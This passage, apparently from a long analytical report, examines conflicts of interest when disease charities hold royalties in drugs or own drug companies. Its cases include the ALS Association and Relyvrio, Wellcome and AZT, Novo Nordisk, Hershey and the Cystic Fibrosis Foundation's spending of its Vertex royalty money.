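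The small size of the stake is another reason to doubt that it drove the campaign. A charity that had raised $115 million in six weeks had little reason to risk its reputation for a gain of $1.1 million at most. It had a larger interest in showing donors that their Ice Bucket Challenge money had achieved something, which an approved drug would do. But it would have had the same interest if it had funded the drug through a plain grant with no repayment clause.

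Paul Melmeyer, head of policy at the Muscular Dystrophy Association, told both panels that the charity does not advocate for specific products. He still reminded them that the FDA often approves drugs for rare diseases on less evidence than usual, a point that in practice helped Amylyx. The charity was following a general rule, so its restraint is weak evidence of what the ALS Association would have done without the repayment clause.

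On this evidence, the campaign probably did not reflect a change in mission, because a charity with the same purpose and no stake would most likely have campaigned too. A further test would be whether the association has backed drugs with repayment clauses more readily than equally promising drugs without them. The association says that some of its many research grants include such clauses.

### What the safeguards prevent

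The ALS Association used several of the safeguards available to a charity with a stake. It disclosed its interest, capped its return, promised to spend the money on research and took outside advice before it backed the drug.

Disclosure lets listeners allow for a possible bias but does not remove it. It helps most when they cannot check a claim themselves, such as a claim about how much risk patients will accept. The panel could assess the trial data directly, so Balas's disclosure probably made little difference to how it judged them. The FDA "encourages" speakers from the public to declare financial ties but lets them speak if they do not. Disclosures also vary in detail. Balas gave the sum and the cap, while Kauffman, five months later, gave only the cap.

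Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision, suits panel members, who vote, better than charities, which only testify. Even for panel members, the rules are loose. According to Kanter and Mankowitz, the FDA does not require recusal when a member is active in an organisation that receives money from the drug's maker. It treats this as an "appearance issue" and can let the member take part under a waiver. It issues such waivers at 27 percent of meetings and has never published them.

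A charity could refuse to testify about any drug in which it has a stake. This would remove the suspicion of bias, but it might silence the organisation that knows the patients best. The Muscular Dystrophy Association has a milder rule against backing specific products. Such a rule stops a charity from promoting its own investment but still lets it argue for looser standards that may benefit its investments.

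A separate investment arm can keep the people who negotiate with companies away from the people who speak to regulators. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Medical Charities Embrace Investment to Speed New Drugs* (2015) lists the diabetes charity JDRF and the Michael J. Fox Foundation among the disease charities that invest in companies, and such charities could set up an arm of this kind. But if the profits flow back to the charity, its leaders still know that approval would help pay for its programmes. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation held its Vertex royalties through an affiliate, and people inside and outside the organisation still treated the $3.3 billion as the foundation's money. To remove the conflict, the arm would have to be independent and send its profits elsewhere, and few charities would then see a reason to set one up.

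A capped return nearly removes a charity's interest in a high price. At Relyvrio's list price, a year's sales to 21 patients would total $3.3 million, the amount of the association's cap. Even if Amylyx had repaid the association through a royalty of only 5 percent, a year's sales to about 420 patients would have reached the cap. A cap does much less to reduce a charity's interest in approval, because a charity that is owed nothing until a drug reaches the market loses the whole repayment if regulators refuse it. The cap reduces that conflict only by keeping the sum small.

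Balas and Kauffman both told the panel about a rule that returns go only to research. The rule prevents staff and directors from enriching themselves, but a charity that values its research still wants the money. The rule may not restrict the charity's spending much either. An organisation that already spends over $100 million on research can put $3.3 million of repayments into research and move the same amount of donations elsewhere.

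Outside review is the most direct check on a charity's judgment. In 2020, the ALS Association asked independent experts to assess confidential data from Amylyx before it took a position on Relyvrio. This made it less likely that the association was relying on its own hopes, but it chose the experts, and outsiders could not examine the data. The association's policy also acknowledges an emotional bias, since many of its staff have connections to people with ALS and "desperately want every experimental treatment to work". That bias would exist even if the association had no financial stake in a treatment.

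### Proposals since 2024

Matthew McCoy, a bioethicist who studies venture philanthropy, told Penn LDI that it was too early to make specific recommendations to policymakers, because his study with Shen and colleagues was one of the first on the subject. He did say that the FDA and the National Institutes of Health should update their view of patient groups. Officials have traditionally seen these groups as independent bodies that company money might corrupt, but many now work as partners of companies. McCoy is also writing ethical guidance for charities that invest in companies, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Faculty Scholars Program*.

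Others have focused on disclosure. Rand and colleagues proposed that the FDA require public speakers to declare their interests, which it could check against charities' tax filings and Open Payments, a US database of company payments to clinicians. Kanter and Mankowitz want the FDA to publish its waivers and rewrite the form on which panel members report their interests, because the form devotes about 2 percent of its space to ties of this kind. In a policy paper on advisory committees, Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, has called for fuller disclosure by patient groups.

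These proposals would have been better at revealing the Alzheimer's Association's $1.4 million than the ALS Association's repayment clause. Kanter and Mankowitz looked for drug companies among the donors to patient groups, but in the ALS case the charity first gave money to the company. A right to future repayment may not appear in payment records until the company pays. To find it, the FDA would have to ask each group what a company might owe it in future and whether the debt depends on approval.

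## Charities that own or control whole companies

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and the ALS Association each had a financial interest in a drug but no say in running the company that sold it. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's chief executive said that it was "not at the table" on price, which is a real limit of a royalty contract. Other charities own a company outright or hold enough votes to choose its directors, so they cannot make the same claim.

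Britain's Wellcome Trust and Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation have each controlled a drug maker during public disputes over its prices. The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania has controlled a chocolate maker for a century, the longest American record of how controlling a company affects a charity.

### Profits without control, and control without profits

An ordinary share carries both a claim on profits and a vote, but founders can separate the two. The charitable foundation behind the German engineering company Bosch owns almost all of the equity but has no voting rights (Thomsen, 2018, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance*). Cafédirect, a British fair-trade coffee company, has the reverse arrangement, in which a nonprofit holds a single special share that lets it veto changes to the company's ethical commitments (Eldar and Ørberg, 2026, *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*).

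Many foundations hold both rights in unequal amounts. They keep shares with extra votes and sell the rest to investors, which raises money without giving up control. The figures below are approximate. The last column ignores tax and assumes that sales volume stays the same.

| Holder | Claim on income | Votes | Share of each extra dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, before its 2014 sale | 10 percent of sales | None | 10 cents |
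| Wellcome Trust, 1986 to 1992 | 75 percent of profits | 75 percent | 75 cents |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025 | 28 percent of profits | 77 percent | 28 cents |
| Hershey Trust | 28 percent of profits | 80 percent | 28 cents |

An owner therefore gains more from a high price than a royalty holder does, and can justify one more easily. By the earlier calculation, a charity with a 10 percent royalty has to do ten times as much good with each dollar as the people who bear the full price would. The multiple falls to about 3.6 for a charity with 28 percent of the profits and to about 1.3 for one with 75 percent. A sole owner that gave away all its profit would only need to spend the money slightly better than its customers would.

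The Novo Nordisk and Hershey charities could also cut prices partly at other shareholders' expense. If Novo Nordisk gave up $100 million of profit to make a drug cheaper, the foundation would bear about $28 million of the loss and outside shareholders the other $72 million. Those shareholders could object that the controlling owner was using their money for its own cause, and company law gives them some protection. A controlling charity therefore has less power over prices than a sole owner, but it can still appoint directors who favour lower prices and dismiss those who do not.

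### The Wellcome Trust and AZT

Henry Wellcome, an American-born drug maker in London, left his company to a charitable trust when he died in 1936. The trust's purpose was medical research, and for 50 years it was the company's only shareholder.

In 1987 the company's American subsidiary, Burroughs Wellcome, won US approval for AZT, the first drug against HIV. A scientist working on a US government grant had first made the compound in 1964, and government researchers had helped show that it acted against the virus. Burroughs Wellcome launched it at up to $10,000 a year per patient, and many people who needed it had no insurance.

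The company cut the price by 20 percent that December. In September 1989, members of the AIDS activist group ACT UP chained themselves to a balcony at the New York Stock Exchange and unfurled a banner that read "Sell Wellcome". Four days later the company cut the price by another 20 percent, to about $6,400, for a total reduction of 36 percent.

At the time, the trust owned about three-quarters of the company. A fall from $10,000 to $6,400 cost it roughly $2,700 a year in pre-tax profit for each patient, if the number of patients stayed the same. That is a much larger loss per patient than any royalty holder would have suffered. A drug's price can therefore fall even when a charity has a large stake in it. But the company itself announced the cuts, under pressure from patients, the press and members of Congress, so they are poor evidence that charitable ownership made the company gentler.

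The trust could say in its defence that it existed to pay for research and had no special duty to people with HIV, whereas the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation existed for the patients who took Vertex's drugs. But the trust did have influence, because with three-quarters of the votes it could have replaced the company's board.

The trust sold about a quarter of its shares to the public in 1986. In 1992 it raised more than £2 billion by reducing its holding to around 40 percent, and in 1995 it sold the rest to a rival, Glaxo. Eldar and Ørberg attribute the sales to financial needs. The company needed to reinvest in research and compete abroad, while the trust needed steady income for its grants and had nearly all its wealth in one business. The timing supports this explanation, because the first sale came a year before AZT reached the market and three years before the stock exchange protest.

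The last sale also raised the question of what a charity owes to a company it has controlled for decades. Wellcome's managers had not sought Glaxo's offer and looked for another bidder, but the trust, their largest shareholder, had already agreed to accept. Thomsen reports that the merger was justified partly as being in the company's best interest. Glaxo soon closed Wellcome's main British research site, at Beckenham. The trust's duty was to medical research in general, so a diversified fund was probably the better asset for it, and its later spending was far larger than it had ever been as an owner.

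### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

Novo Nordisk, a Danish company that makes insulin and the diabetes and obesity drug semaglutide (sold as Ozempic and Wegovy), has had foundation owners since the 1920s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds its shares in the drug company through a wholly owned investment company. The foundation's articles require it to provide a stable basis for the drug company's business and to support scientific and humanitarian work, including hospital care for diabetes in Denmark. In 2024 the foundation received about $0.8 billion in dividends from the drug company and its other investments and made about $1.2 billion in grants, according to Eldar and Ørberg.

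The Novo Nordisk Foundation's first purpose, set out in its founding documents, is to protect the company, so it is hard to accuse the foundation of changing its mission when it does so. Critics can ask whether a disease charity that protects a company's income has put the company before its patients, but those who dislike the result at the foundation have to object to the purpose itself. The foundation has also never existed without the business, so there is no earlier period to compare.

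The Novo Nordisk Foundation's most important decision as an owner was to refuse to sell. In the 1990s and 2000s, as drug companies merged and Novo Nordisk lost sales to competitors such as Sanofi, its managers discussed mergers with several larger companies. The foundation's board insisted on keeping control unless someone could show clearly that a sale would leave the foundation much better off. Novo Nordisk kept working on GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that regulates blood sugar and appetite, while some competitors gave up on theirs. That research led to semaglutide.

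Eldar and Ørberg attribute this persistence to the foundation's interest in long-term income and its medical expertise. They may be right, but their argument rests on a single success, and a larger owner might also have continued the research. The Wellcome Trust faced a similar choice at about the same time, decided to sell, and also became one of the richest charities in Europe.

The foundation was then drawn into a dispute over the price of semaglutide. In 2024 a US Senate committee led by Bernie Sanders publicised figures showing that Ozempic's list price was $969 a month in the United States and $59 in Germany, while Wegovy's was $1,349 in the United States and $92 in Britain. Novo Nordisk's chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, replied at a hearing that the intermediaries who negotiate for American insurers take a large part of the list price as rebates.

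Novo Nordisk's closest rival, Eli Lilly, is investor-owned, so comparing their prices gives a rough check on whether foundation ownership restrained Novo's. At the end of 2023, Lilly listed its obesity drug Zepbound at about $1,060 a month, a fifth less than Novo's Wegovy. Lilly's diabetes drug Mounjaro cost slightly more than Novo's Ozempic. List prices don't include rebates, and two companies are a tiny sample, but the comparison doesn't suggest that a charity's control made semaglutide cheaper.

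In 2025 the foundation openly used its control for commercial reasons. Lilly's drugs were overtaking Novo Nordisk's, American pharmacies were selling cheap copies of semaglutide, and Novo's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak. In May the company announced that Jørgensen would leave. In October its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors said they would step down because the foundation wanted a more sweeping change to the board than they did. In November, shareholders elected Lars Rebien Sørensen, the foundation's chair and a former chief executive of the company, to chair the company too.

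A foundation that can remove most of a board over lost sales could do the same over drug prices. That same month the company cut the price of Wegovy for Americans who pay for it themselves from $499 to $349 a month. The cut helped patients and made business sense, since people without coverage buy more when the price falls, and the company was under pressure from Lilly and the US government.

### The Hershey Trust

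In 1918 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey transferred his company to a charitable trust that supports a free boarding school for poor children. The trust now has about 80 percent of the votes and 28 percent of the equity, according to Kurie's *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*. Successive trustees have chosen to keep control, though Hershey did not require it.

In 2002 the trustees voted to sell the controlling stake because they worried that the school depended too heavily on one company. A sale to Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker, would almost certainly have led to closures in the town of Hershey. Workers, residents and former pupils campaigned against it. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who oversees charities and was then running for governor, asked a local court to halt the sale, and the court agreed. The trustees dropped the sale, and several resigned. The state then required its attorney general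 to review any future sale.

The trustees had proposed spreading the school's money over many assets, as a cautious investor normally would. They may have had other motives too, since many in the town believed that they wanted money for projects outside the school's core mission. The court protected townspeople whom the trust had never formally promised to serve. These people had come to depend on the charity because it owned the company, and the state put their interests ahead of the school's when the two conflicted.

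In 2008 two American law professors, Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, estimated that blocking the sale of Hershey destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth and left the trust about $850 million poorer. They blamed charitable control for the loss. Hershey's share price had risen from $62.50 to $78.30 when news of the sale broke, then fallen to $65 after the trustees abandoned it. Hansmann and Thomsen (2018), in *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, reply that the study rests on one brief episode. Over the four years around it, Hershey's shares did much better than the industry average and the Dow Jones index, and they have done so consistently for at least 35 years.

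Both claims can be true, because a company can perform well under a charity and still be worth more to a competitor, which can close duplicate factories and face less competition afterwards. The reply shows that the trust has not damaged the business, but not that the school was better off holding the shares in 2002. A full accounting would also count the jobs the town would have lost in a sale.

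Kurie writes that accusations of self-dealing, repeated lawsuits and more state intervention followed. The best-known accusation was about a struggling golf course that the charity bought in 2006 for about $12 million, well above its appraised value. The attorney general closed an investigation in 2013 after the trustees accepted new rules on pay and conflicts of interest. A second agreement in 2016 tightened those rules, and several long-serving trustees left.

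These scandals mostly involved trustees and their associates, and could also have happened at a charity with a large ordinary endowment. Control of a company did make them easier, because nobody outside the trust could vote the trustees out and the company kept supplying income however they behaved. Only the attorney general could discipline them, and he acted after newspapers and local people had complained.

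### The American limit on business holdings

Few American charities control a company as Hershey's does, because Congress has limited private foundations' business holdings since 1969. A foundation and its major donors, with their relatives, may together hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. If they hold more, the foundation pays a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess, and then 200 percent if it still has not sold the excess. The limit does not stop a foundation from holding a royalty, because a royalty is not a share in a business.

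Congress was responding to a 1965 US Treasury report that described several abuses. Some donors gave shares in the family business to a foundation, took the tax benefits and kept running the business through the foundation. Some foundations reinvested their companies' earnings for years and gave little to charity. Their managers became absorbed in business, and rivals complained of competing with companies whose owner paid no tax on its income. Thomsen quotes an example cited in support of the law, an unnamed foundation that controlled 26 corporations, including a large newspaper, its state's biggest radio station, several banks and three large hotels, mostly in one city.

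Thomsen also summarises a critique by Joel Fleishman, who called the limit "a wrong-headed idea, unevenly applied". Fleishman argued that other rules already dealt with most of the abuses, since the same law banned self-dealing and made foundations pay out a minimum each year, now 5 percent of their assets. He also thought a large foundation could easily set up separate offices for its business and its grants. This last point is weaker than the others, because the company has taken up so much of the Hershey trustees' attention. But a payout rule does address hoarding more directly than a limit on shares does.

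The limit does apply unevenly. It does not cover public charities, so the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation could have bought a controlling stake in a drug company. The Hershey Trust is exempt because tax law treats it as a supporting organisation of the school. OpenAI's nonprofit parent avoided the limit by raising money from enough donors to count as a public charity. Eldar and Ørberg think Congress worried about the wrong people. In their view, a donor with no money in the business will usually want the charity to keep to its mission, and an outside investor in the company who gains influence over the charity is a greater danger.

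The actor Paul Newman left his food company, Newman's Own, to his foundation when he died in 2008, and by 2018 the foundation was facing a deadline to sell most of it. That year, Congress made an exception that lets a private foundation own a whole company if it holds all the votes, the company pays out all of its net operating income to the foundation, and the donor's family does not control both the company and the foundation. Under these conditions, the company cannot sell shares to outside investors or save much for growth, so the exception suits a food company like Newman's Own much better than a drug developer.

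### How Danish law differs

Danish law lets a foundation control a company indefinitely and regulates what the foundation does with the income. The founder's gift is irrevocable. A foundation may have a business purpose, a charitable purpose or both, and a government authority checks that it obeys its charter.

Denmark had the same trouble with hoarding as the United States. A government survey found that in 1982, 64.4 percent of such foundations made no distributions, and the foundations put 78 percent of their income into their own reserves. Parliament responded with a law in 1984 that, with its successors, requires reasonable distributions. Eldar and Ørberg describe a case in which the regulator enforced this requirement against a foundation that owned all the shares in a company. The company had distributed only 6 percent of its surplus, and half of that had gone to the foundation's stated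 purposes. The foundation pointed to the company's investments and to donations it had made directly. The regulator was not persuaded and told the foundation to use its power as a shareholder to obtain more.

| | United States, private foundations | Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| Control of a company | Up to 20 percent of votes, or all of them under the 2018 exception | No limit |
| Giving | At least 5 percent of assets a year | A reasonable amount, as the regulator judges |
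| Independence | Limits on holdings shared with donors, and bans on self-dealing | At least a third of the board independent of the founder's family |
| Enforcement | Mostly through taxes | Regulator can demand information and replace the board |

Elsewhere the rules are less explicit. Philea's *Foundations can do more than philanthropy* (2026) says that European law has rarely recognised foundations as both philanthropic institutions and business owners.

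None of these rules governs the prices a charity's company charges. The Danish authority may not overrule a business decision, and a duty to distribute income gives the foundation one more reason to want profits. Eldar and Ørberg's framework has the same gap. They distinguish companies that a nonprofit controls for income, such as Novo Nordisk, from those it controls so that the business itself does good, such as a bakery that hires people who struggle to find work. For the first kind, they define mission drift as a failure to get money to the beneficiaries. By that definition, a foundation that overcharged diabetics and gave all the proceeds to diabetes research would have kept to its mission. The definition works for companies that sell beer or watches, but less well for drug companies, because some of their customers are the people the charity means to help.

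In *Enterprise Foundations*, Darryll Jones asks whether the law requires a tax-exempt parent to use its control of a company in a way that fits the reason for its exemption. If it did, a health charity might have to justify its company's prices to the tax authorities.

### How foundation-owned companies perform

Foundations control some of the most successful companies in northern Europe. Thomsen, a Danish economist who has studied foundation-owned companies since the 1990s, estimates that they account for 5 percent of Denmark's employment, half of its research spending and 70 percent of its stock market's value. Economists had long expected such companies to do badly, because the people in charge do not share in the profits, nobody can remove them, and no buyer can take the company over.

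His review covers most of the older studies. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) added the first large international comparison, matching listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry.

| Companies compared | Result for foundation-owned companies |
|---|---|
| Largest Danish companies, 1982–92 | No significant difference in returns; steadier earnings |
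| All Danish foundation-owned companies, 2000–12 | Lower returns overall, but higher among large companies; sales grew 4.8 percent a year against 6.7 percent |
| German companies matched by size and industry | Significantly lower return on equity; no significant difference in return on assets |
| Danish companies that switched to foundation ownership | No significant change after the switch |
| Listed companies worldwide, 2001–20 | Return on assets 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher; higher market valuation |

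The newest study reports the most favourable result, and it also found a larger advantage in the life sciences. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that patients and doctors cannot easily judge a drug's quality and may trust a company more if its owner is not out for profit. Pricing power could also explain the result, because a foundation that keeps a company independent through a long patent would report high returns whether customers trusted the company or had no alternative. The sample had only 97 foundation-owned companies with complete data, so a few drug makers could account for much of the life-science effect.

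Nine foundations with business interests, including those behind Carlsberg and Lundbeck, helped fund that study, and Thomsen also had a grant from the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Schröder and Thomsen disclose this conflict of interest, which is a reason to give weight to Thomsen's less flattering findings, such as the poor performance of small companies.

Foundation-owned companies also last longer. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Thomsen and three colleagues, found that these companies borrow less and replace their managers less often than other Danish companies. Low debt plausibly helps a company survive a bad year. But part of the longevity comes from the owner's refusal to sell. Profitable investor-owned companies are often absorbed by larger ones, as Wellcome was, and their shareholders may be happy with the sale.

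### How far selection explains the results

Founders rarely set up a perpetual foundation to own a failing business. If foundations take over only strong companies, those companies may perform well later for reasons unrelated to their owner.

Hansmann and Thomsen reply that foundations had owned the Danish companies in their sample for about four decades on average, and a head start seldom lasts that long. Schröder and Thomsen make the same argument about companies that foundations had owned for an average of 44 years. They also found that foundation-owned companies held their market value better than matched companies after the 2008 financial crisis, when ownership had no time to change. This is reasonable evidence against a simple head start. But a strong brand or a research tradition can last for decades, and the crisis result might reflect low debt, which a cautious investor-owned company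 could also choose.

The Danish comparisons are also biased in favor of foundation ownership. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable investor-owned companies, which then leave the stock exchange and the data. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the data.

The study of companies that switched is the most direct test because it compares the same businesses before and after, and with similar ones that did not switch. It found no significant effect in either direction. Together with the international results, this suggests that strong companies tend to end up owned by foundations and that foundations mostly do them no harm. This is still important because the standard theory predicts harm.

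Foundation ownership has a much worse record where no successful founder selected the company. A 1988 Danish law let savings associations become listed banks under foundation control. Seventeen did, and only six survived to 2009. Italy created dozens of foundations to own its former savings banks in the 1990s, and local politicians came to dominate their boards. According to Thomsen, those banks had more bad loans and less capital than others. Foundation control evidently doesn't protect a company from a poor board.

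### What makes a foundation a good owner

Hansmann and Thomsen, who published a final version of their paper in 2021, compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another. They gave each foundation a point for each of six features:

- It shares no more than two directors with the company.
- Private investors own some of the company's shares.
- The company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
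- The foundation owns more than one company.
- Its office is at a different address.
- Its charter includes a general charitable purpose.

A company whose outside shares trade on the exchange cannot get the point for private investors, so the maximum score is five. The average was 2.1. Each extra point was associated with a return on assets about 1.1 percentage points higher, and the average return was 5 percent. The features all put distance between the foundation and the managers, and the two economists argue that this helps directors judge the company as an owner would. Returns were highest where the boards shared one or two members and lower where they shared none, which suggests that a foundation needs someone who knows the business and enough others who do not run it.

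The economists tested the direction of cause and effect. Foundations' scores in 1998 predicted company profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict later scores. However, scores barely changed over time, so the study mostly compares different companies. The link vanished when the economists looked only at changes within each company. The sample was also too small to show which of the features matters.

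High-scoring foundations changed their companies' chief executives more often, especially when profits were poor. The other Danish research, however, counts infrequent changes of manager as a sign of healthy long-term ownership. Probably both are partly right, and a foundation does best to keep good managers and remove bad ones, as Novo Nordisk's foundation did in 2025. That foundation also made its own chair the company's chair, which reduced the distance that raises a foundation's score on the index, although Hansmann and Thomsen found the best returns in a range that includes one shared director.

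"Good" in this research means good for profits. Hansmann and Thomsen included the charitable purpose in their index because they expected it to make directors keener on profits, so that they could give more away. The evidence for that was weak, but the modest charity reasons the same way when it defends a high price for the sake of its research. Thomsen's review reports that foundation-owned companies pay staff well and dismiss them less often, so their owners may accept lower profits for some people's benefit. Employees sit on many Danish company boards and live near the head office, advantages that patients in other countries who pay for the company's drugs don't have.

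## What charities did with the money after selling

The Wellcome Trust sold its drug company and put the money into a portfolio of ordinary investments. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation sold royalties for $3.3 billion in 2014 and $575 million in 2020, and the British charity LifeArc sold royalties on a cancer drug in 2019. After selling its stake, a charity no longer has a company's income to protect, so any later change in its conduct is more likely to come from its wealth.

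### The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's accounts

According to BioPharma Dive, the 2014 sale made the foundation the largest disease charity in the United States by net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). Scientific American put the $3.3 billion at about 20 times the foundation's budget for the previous year, which implies a budget of roughly $165 million.

The table tracks the money from 2011. The figures for 2017 to 2023 come mainly from audited accounts, including the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021) and *Statements of Financial Position*. Those for other years come from tax filings compiled in ProPublica's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*, Impala's *Cystic Fibrosis Foundation* and Cause IQ's *Program areas at Cystic Fibrosis Foundation*. Local chapters filed separate returns until 2015, so earlier spending is not comparable. The last column shows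 total spending divided by net assets at the start of the year.

| Year | Net assets at year end ($m) | Total spending ($m) | Of which research and care ($m) | Raised from the public ($m) | Share of reserves spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 175 | – | – | – | – |
| 2013 | 598 | – | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 3,814 | – | – | 118 | – |
| 2015 | 3,679 | – | – | 113 | – |
| 2016 | 3,732 | 300 | – | 117 | 8.1% |
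| 2017 | 4,194 | 289 | 214 | 111 | 7.8% |
| 2018 | 3,775 | 323 | 237 | 108 | 7.7% |
| 2019 | 4,237 | 340 | 246 | 109 | 9.0% |
| 2020 | 5,099 | 373 | 282 | 73 | 8.8% |
| 2021 | 5,417 | 365 | 276 | 87 | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 4,444 | 383 | 282 | 98 | 7.1% |
| 2023 | 4,593 | 427 | 318 | 87 | 9.6% |
| 2024 | 4,694 | 439 | – | 96 | 9.6% |

The 2024 spending figure is slightly too high to compare directly with the 2023 figure. In 2023 the tax return showed $16 million more spending than the audited accounts, and the whole difference was in administration. The extra amount is probably the cost of managing the investments, which the audited accounts subtract from investment returns.

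Donations pay for part of the foundation's spending, and the rest comes from its reserves. It drew about 5 percent of those reserves in 2017 and between 7 and 8 percent in 2023 and 2024. As a public charity, it is not subject to the 5 percent minimum payout for American private foundations, but it has met that standard in nearly every year.

It has done so without greatly reducing its reserves. From 2017 to 2023 it spent $2.5 billion, while its investments earned about $1.9 billion, donors gave $670 million and the second royalty sale brought in $571 million. At the end of 2024 it held almost $900 million more than at the end of 2014. Consumer prices rose about a third over that decade, so the reserves lost a little buying power.

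The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation reports its unrestricted reserves to donors as a multiple of its annual budget. The multiple was about 14 for 2022 (*2022 Breath of Life Auction*). It fell to about 10 for 2023 (*Reports and Financials*), after a $711 million investment loss in 2022. It was back up to 11 for 2025 and is now 13 for 2026 (*Make Your Year-End Gift Today*).

A multiple of 13 means the foundation planned to spend about 7.7 percent of its reserves, down from about 9 percent for 2025. At the end of 2024 it had $4.67 billion free of donor restrictions, so the 2025 budget was probably around $425 million. For the multiple to reach 13 a year later, either the reserves grew to about $5.5 billion or the budget fell.

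### Where the money went

In a letter announcing the 2014 sale, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation promised new drugs, better care, more help for the growing number of adult patients and research towards a cure. Research and care have made up about three-quarters of its spending every year since 2017, and the amount spent on them rose by almost half between 2017 and 2023. Spending on community services, a much smaller item, grew by a third to $24 million.

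Most of the increase went to research. In 2018 the foundation awarded $101 million for drug development, 19 percent more than the year before, while its grants to care centres fell from $34 million to $32 million. Patient assistance and similar grants came to less than $3 million. This fits Beall's 2014 argument that paying for patients' drugs would quickly use up the windfall. The foundation also helps patients in cheaper ways. Its case managers took more than 9,000 calls in 2020 about insurance, food and money, and it sent out 17,000 devices for measuring lung function at home, according to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's *2020 Annual Report* (2021).

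The largest new programme was for people whom Vertex's drugs do not help. In October 2019, the month the FDA approved Trikafta, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation (2019) announced Path to a Cure, on which it intended to spend $500 million through 2025. BioPharma Dive reported that Vertex's drugs could by then treat around 90 percent of patients. Many of the rest have "nonsense" mutations, which put a stop signal partway through the gene, so the cell makes no complete CFTR protein for a drug to repair. About 12 percent of patients have at least one such mutation, though some still benefit from Vertex's drugs because their other copy of the gene has a different mutation.

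Path to a Cure funds three kinds of treatment. The first repairs the faulty protein, as Vertex's drugs do. The second restores the protein where the body makes none, for example by delivering mRNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. The third, genetic treatment, would correct the faulty gene or supply a healthy one. Its main obstacle is delivery, because the lungs are good at keeping foreign material out of their cells.

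The foundation spent $80.8 million on this work in 2020, up 180 percent from 2018, when it must have spent about $29 million. At the 2020 rate, it would have spent the $500 million almost exactly on schedule. The programme expanded existing work, since the foundation had earlier committed $72 million to nonsense and rare mutations, according to Cystic Fibrosis News Today's *CFF's Preston Campbell*.

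About two years after the launch, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation reported 16 new industry contracts for the year so far (*Explore our progress to find a cure for CF*). Under one of them, it promised up to $8.4 million to SpliSense, a company working on mutations that disrupt how cells process the gene's instructions. Later commitments include up to $15 million for the gene-editing company Prime Medicine and up to $11 million for a trial of 4D Molecular Therapeutics' inhaled gene therapy (*Research and care update*, 2025). By the end of 2024 the foundation was supporting half a dozen genetic therapies in trials (*2024 Annual Report*), none of which has yet been approved.

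Path to a Cure is a large change in what the foundation does. The foundation's wealth made the programme affordable, but its purpose explains the programme's aim. A charity for everyone with cystic fibrosis would naturally turn to the remaining 10 percent of patients once a company had treated the other 90. These patients are also the least attractive market, because they are few and have many different mutations. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than others to have a mutation that an approved drug can treat.

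Other spending supports the same conclusion. In 2020 the foundation spent $73.9 million on infections, diabetes, digestive problems and other complications of the disease. It also helped fund SIMPLIFY, a study of whether patients can safely cut down their daily treatments. A charity seeking royalties would have little reason to fund a study that could reduce the use of drugs.

Wealth has changed the organisation's staff more visibly than its aims. In 2023 four of its five highest-paid employees managed investments, and the chief investment officer earned $2.7 million, twice as much as the chief executive, Michael Boyle. Boyle received about $1.4 million, slightly less after inflation than the roughly $1.1 million his predecessor Beall received from the foundation and its affiliate in 2013. Beall's pay rose to $2.4 million in 2015, but he stepped down that year, so a one-off retirement payment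 may explain the increase.

In 2024 salaries and benefits grew by 13 percent, while grants grew by 1 percent and programme spending fell by 4 percent. One year does not establish a trend, but a few more like it would support the complaint that rich charities end up spending on themselves.

### Kolchinsky's prediction about competition

Kolchinsky defended the 2014 sale because he predicted that the proceeds would bring Vertex more than a dozen competitors and make treatment cheaper.

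He was roughly right about the number of competitors. At the end of 2020, the foundation's list of cystic fibrosis drugs in development included about 15 from organisations other than Vertex that were meant to restore CFTR protein function. The foundation did not fund every drug on that list, but it had more than 20 active agreements with companies under Path to a Cure alone.

He was wrong about what followed. None of those 15 candidates has become an approved drug, and Vertex still sells every approved drug that treats the cause of the disease. Two of Vertex's own compounds on the same list became ingredients of Alyftrek, which the FDA approved in 2024. Vertex's list price for a year of treatment rose from $311,000 for Kalydeco in 2014 to more than $326,000 for Trikafta at the end of 2023. After inflation, that is a fall of about a fifth, and Trikafta helps far more people. But competition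 can hardly be the reason for the fall, because Vertex had no rival on the market.

One explanation is how well Vertex's drugs work. A new drug now has to improve on Trikafta, and patients who are doing well on it have little reason to stop taking it for a trial. Even companies developing genetic therapies struggle to recruit, because most patients already take Vertex's drugs. The foundation can fund a rival's research, but it cannot remove this obstacle.

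The foundation also spent relatively little on drugs that would compete with Vertex for the same patients. In 2024 it committed up to $6.6 million more to Sionna Therapeutics, which is developing an alternative to Vertex's drugs. That was less than half of what it offered Prime Medicine. The foundation hoped that Sionna's drug would work better or cause fewer side effects for some people, and did not mention price. It put patients without a treatment first, as one would expect from its purpose, but this did little to make Trikafta cheaper.

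Kolchinsky may still prove right. The foundation's first contract with Aurora took 12 years to produce Kalydeco, and 12 years have passed since the royalty sale. A gene therapy that worked for every mutation would compete with Vertex for all of its patients. But Vertex is also testing an mRNA therapy, and Kolchinsky warned that Vertex could buy its smaller rivals.

His price prediction was wrong, which weakens his defence of the sale but does not show that the sale was a mistake. The money paid for research on people with no treatment, and this was a good use of it whatever happened to prices.

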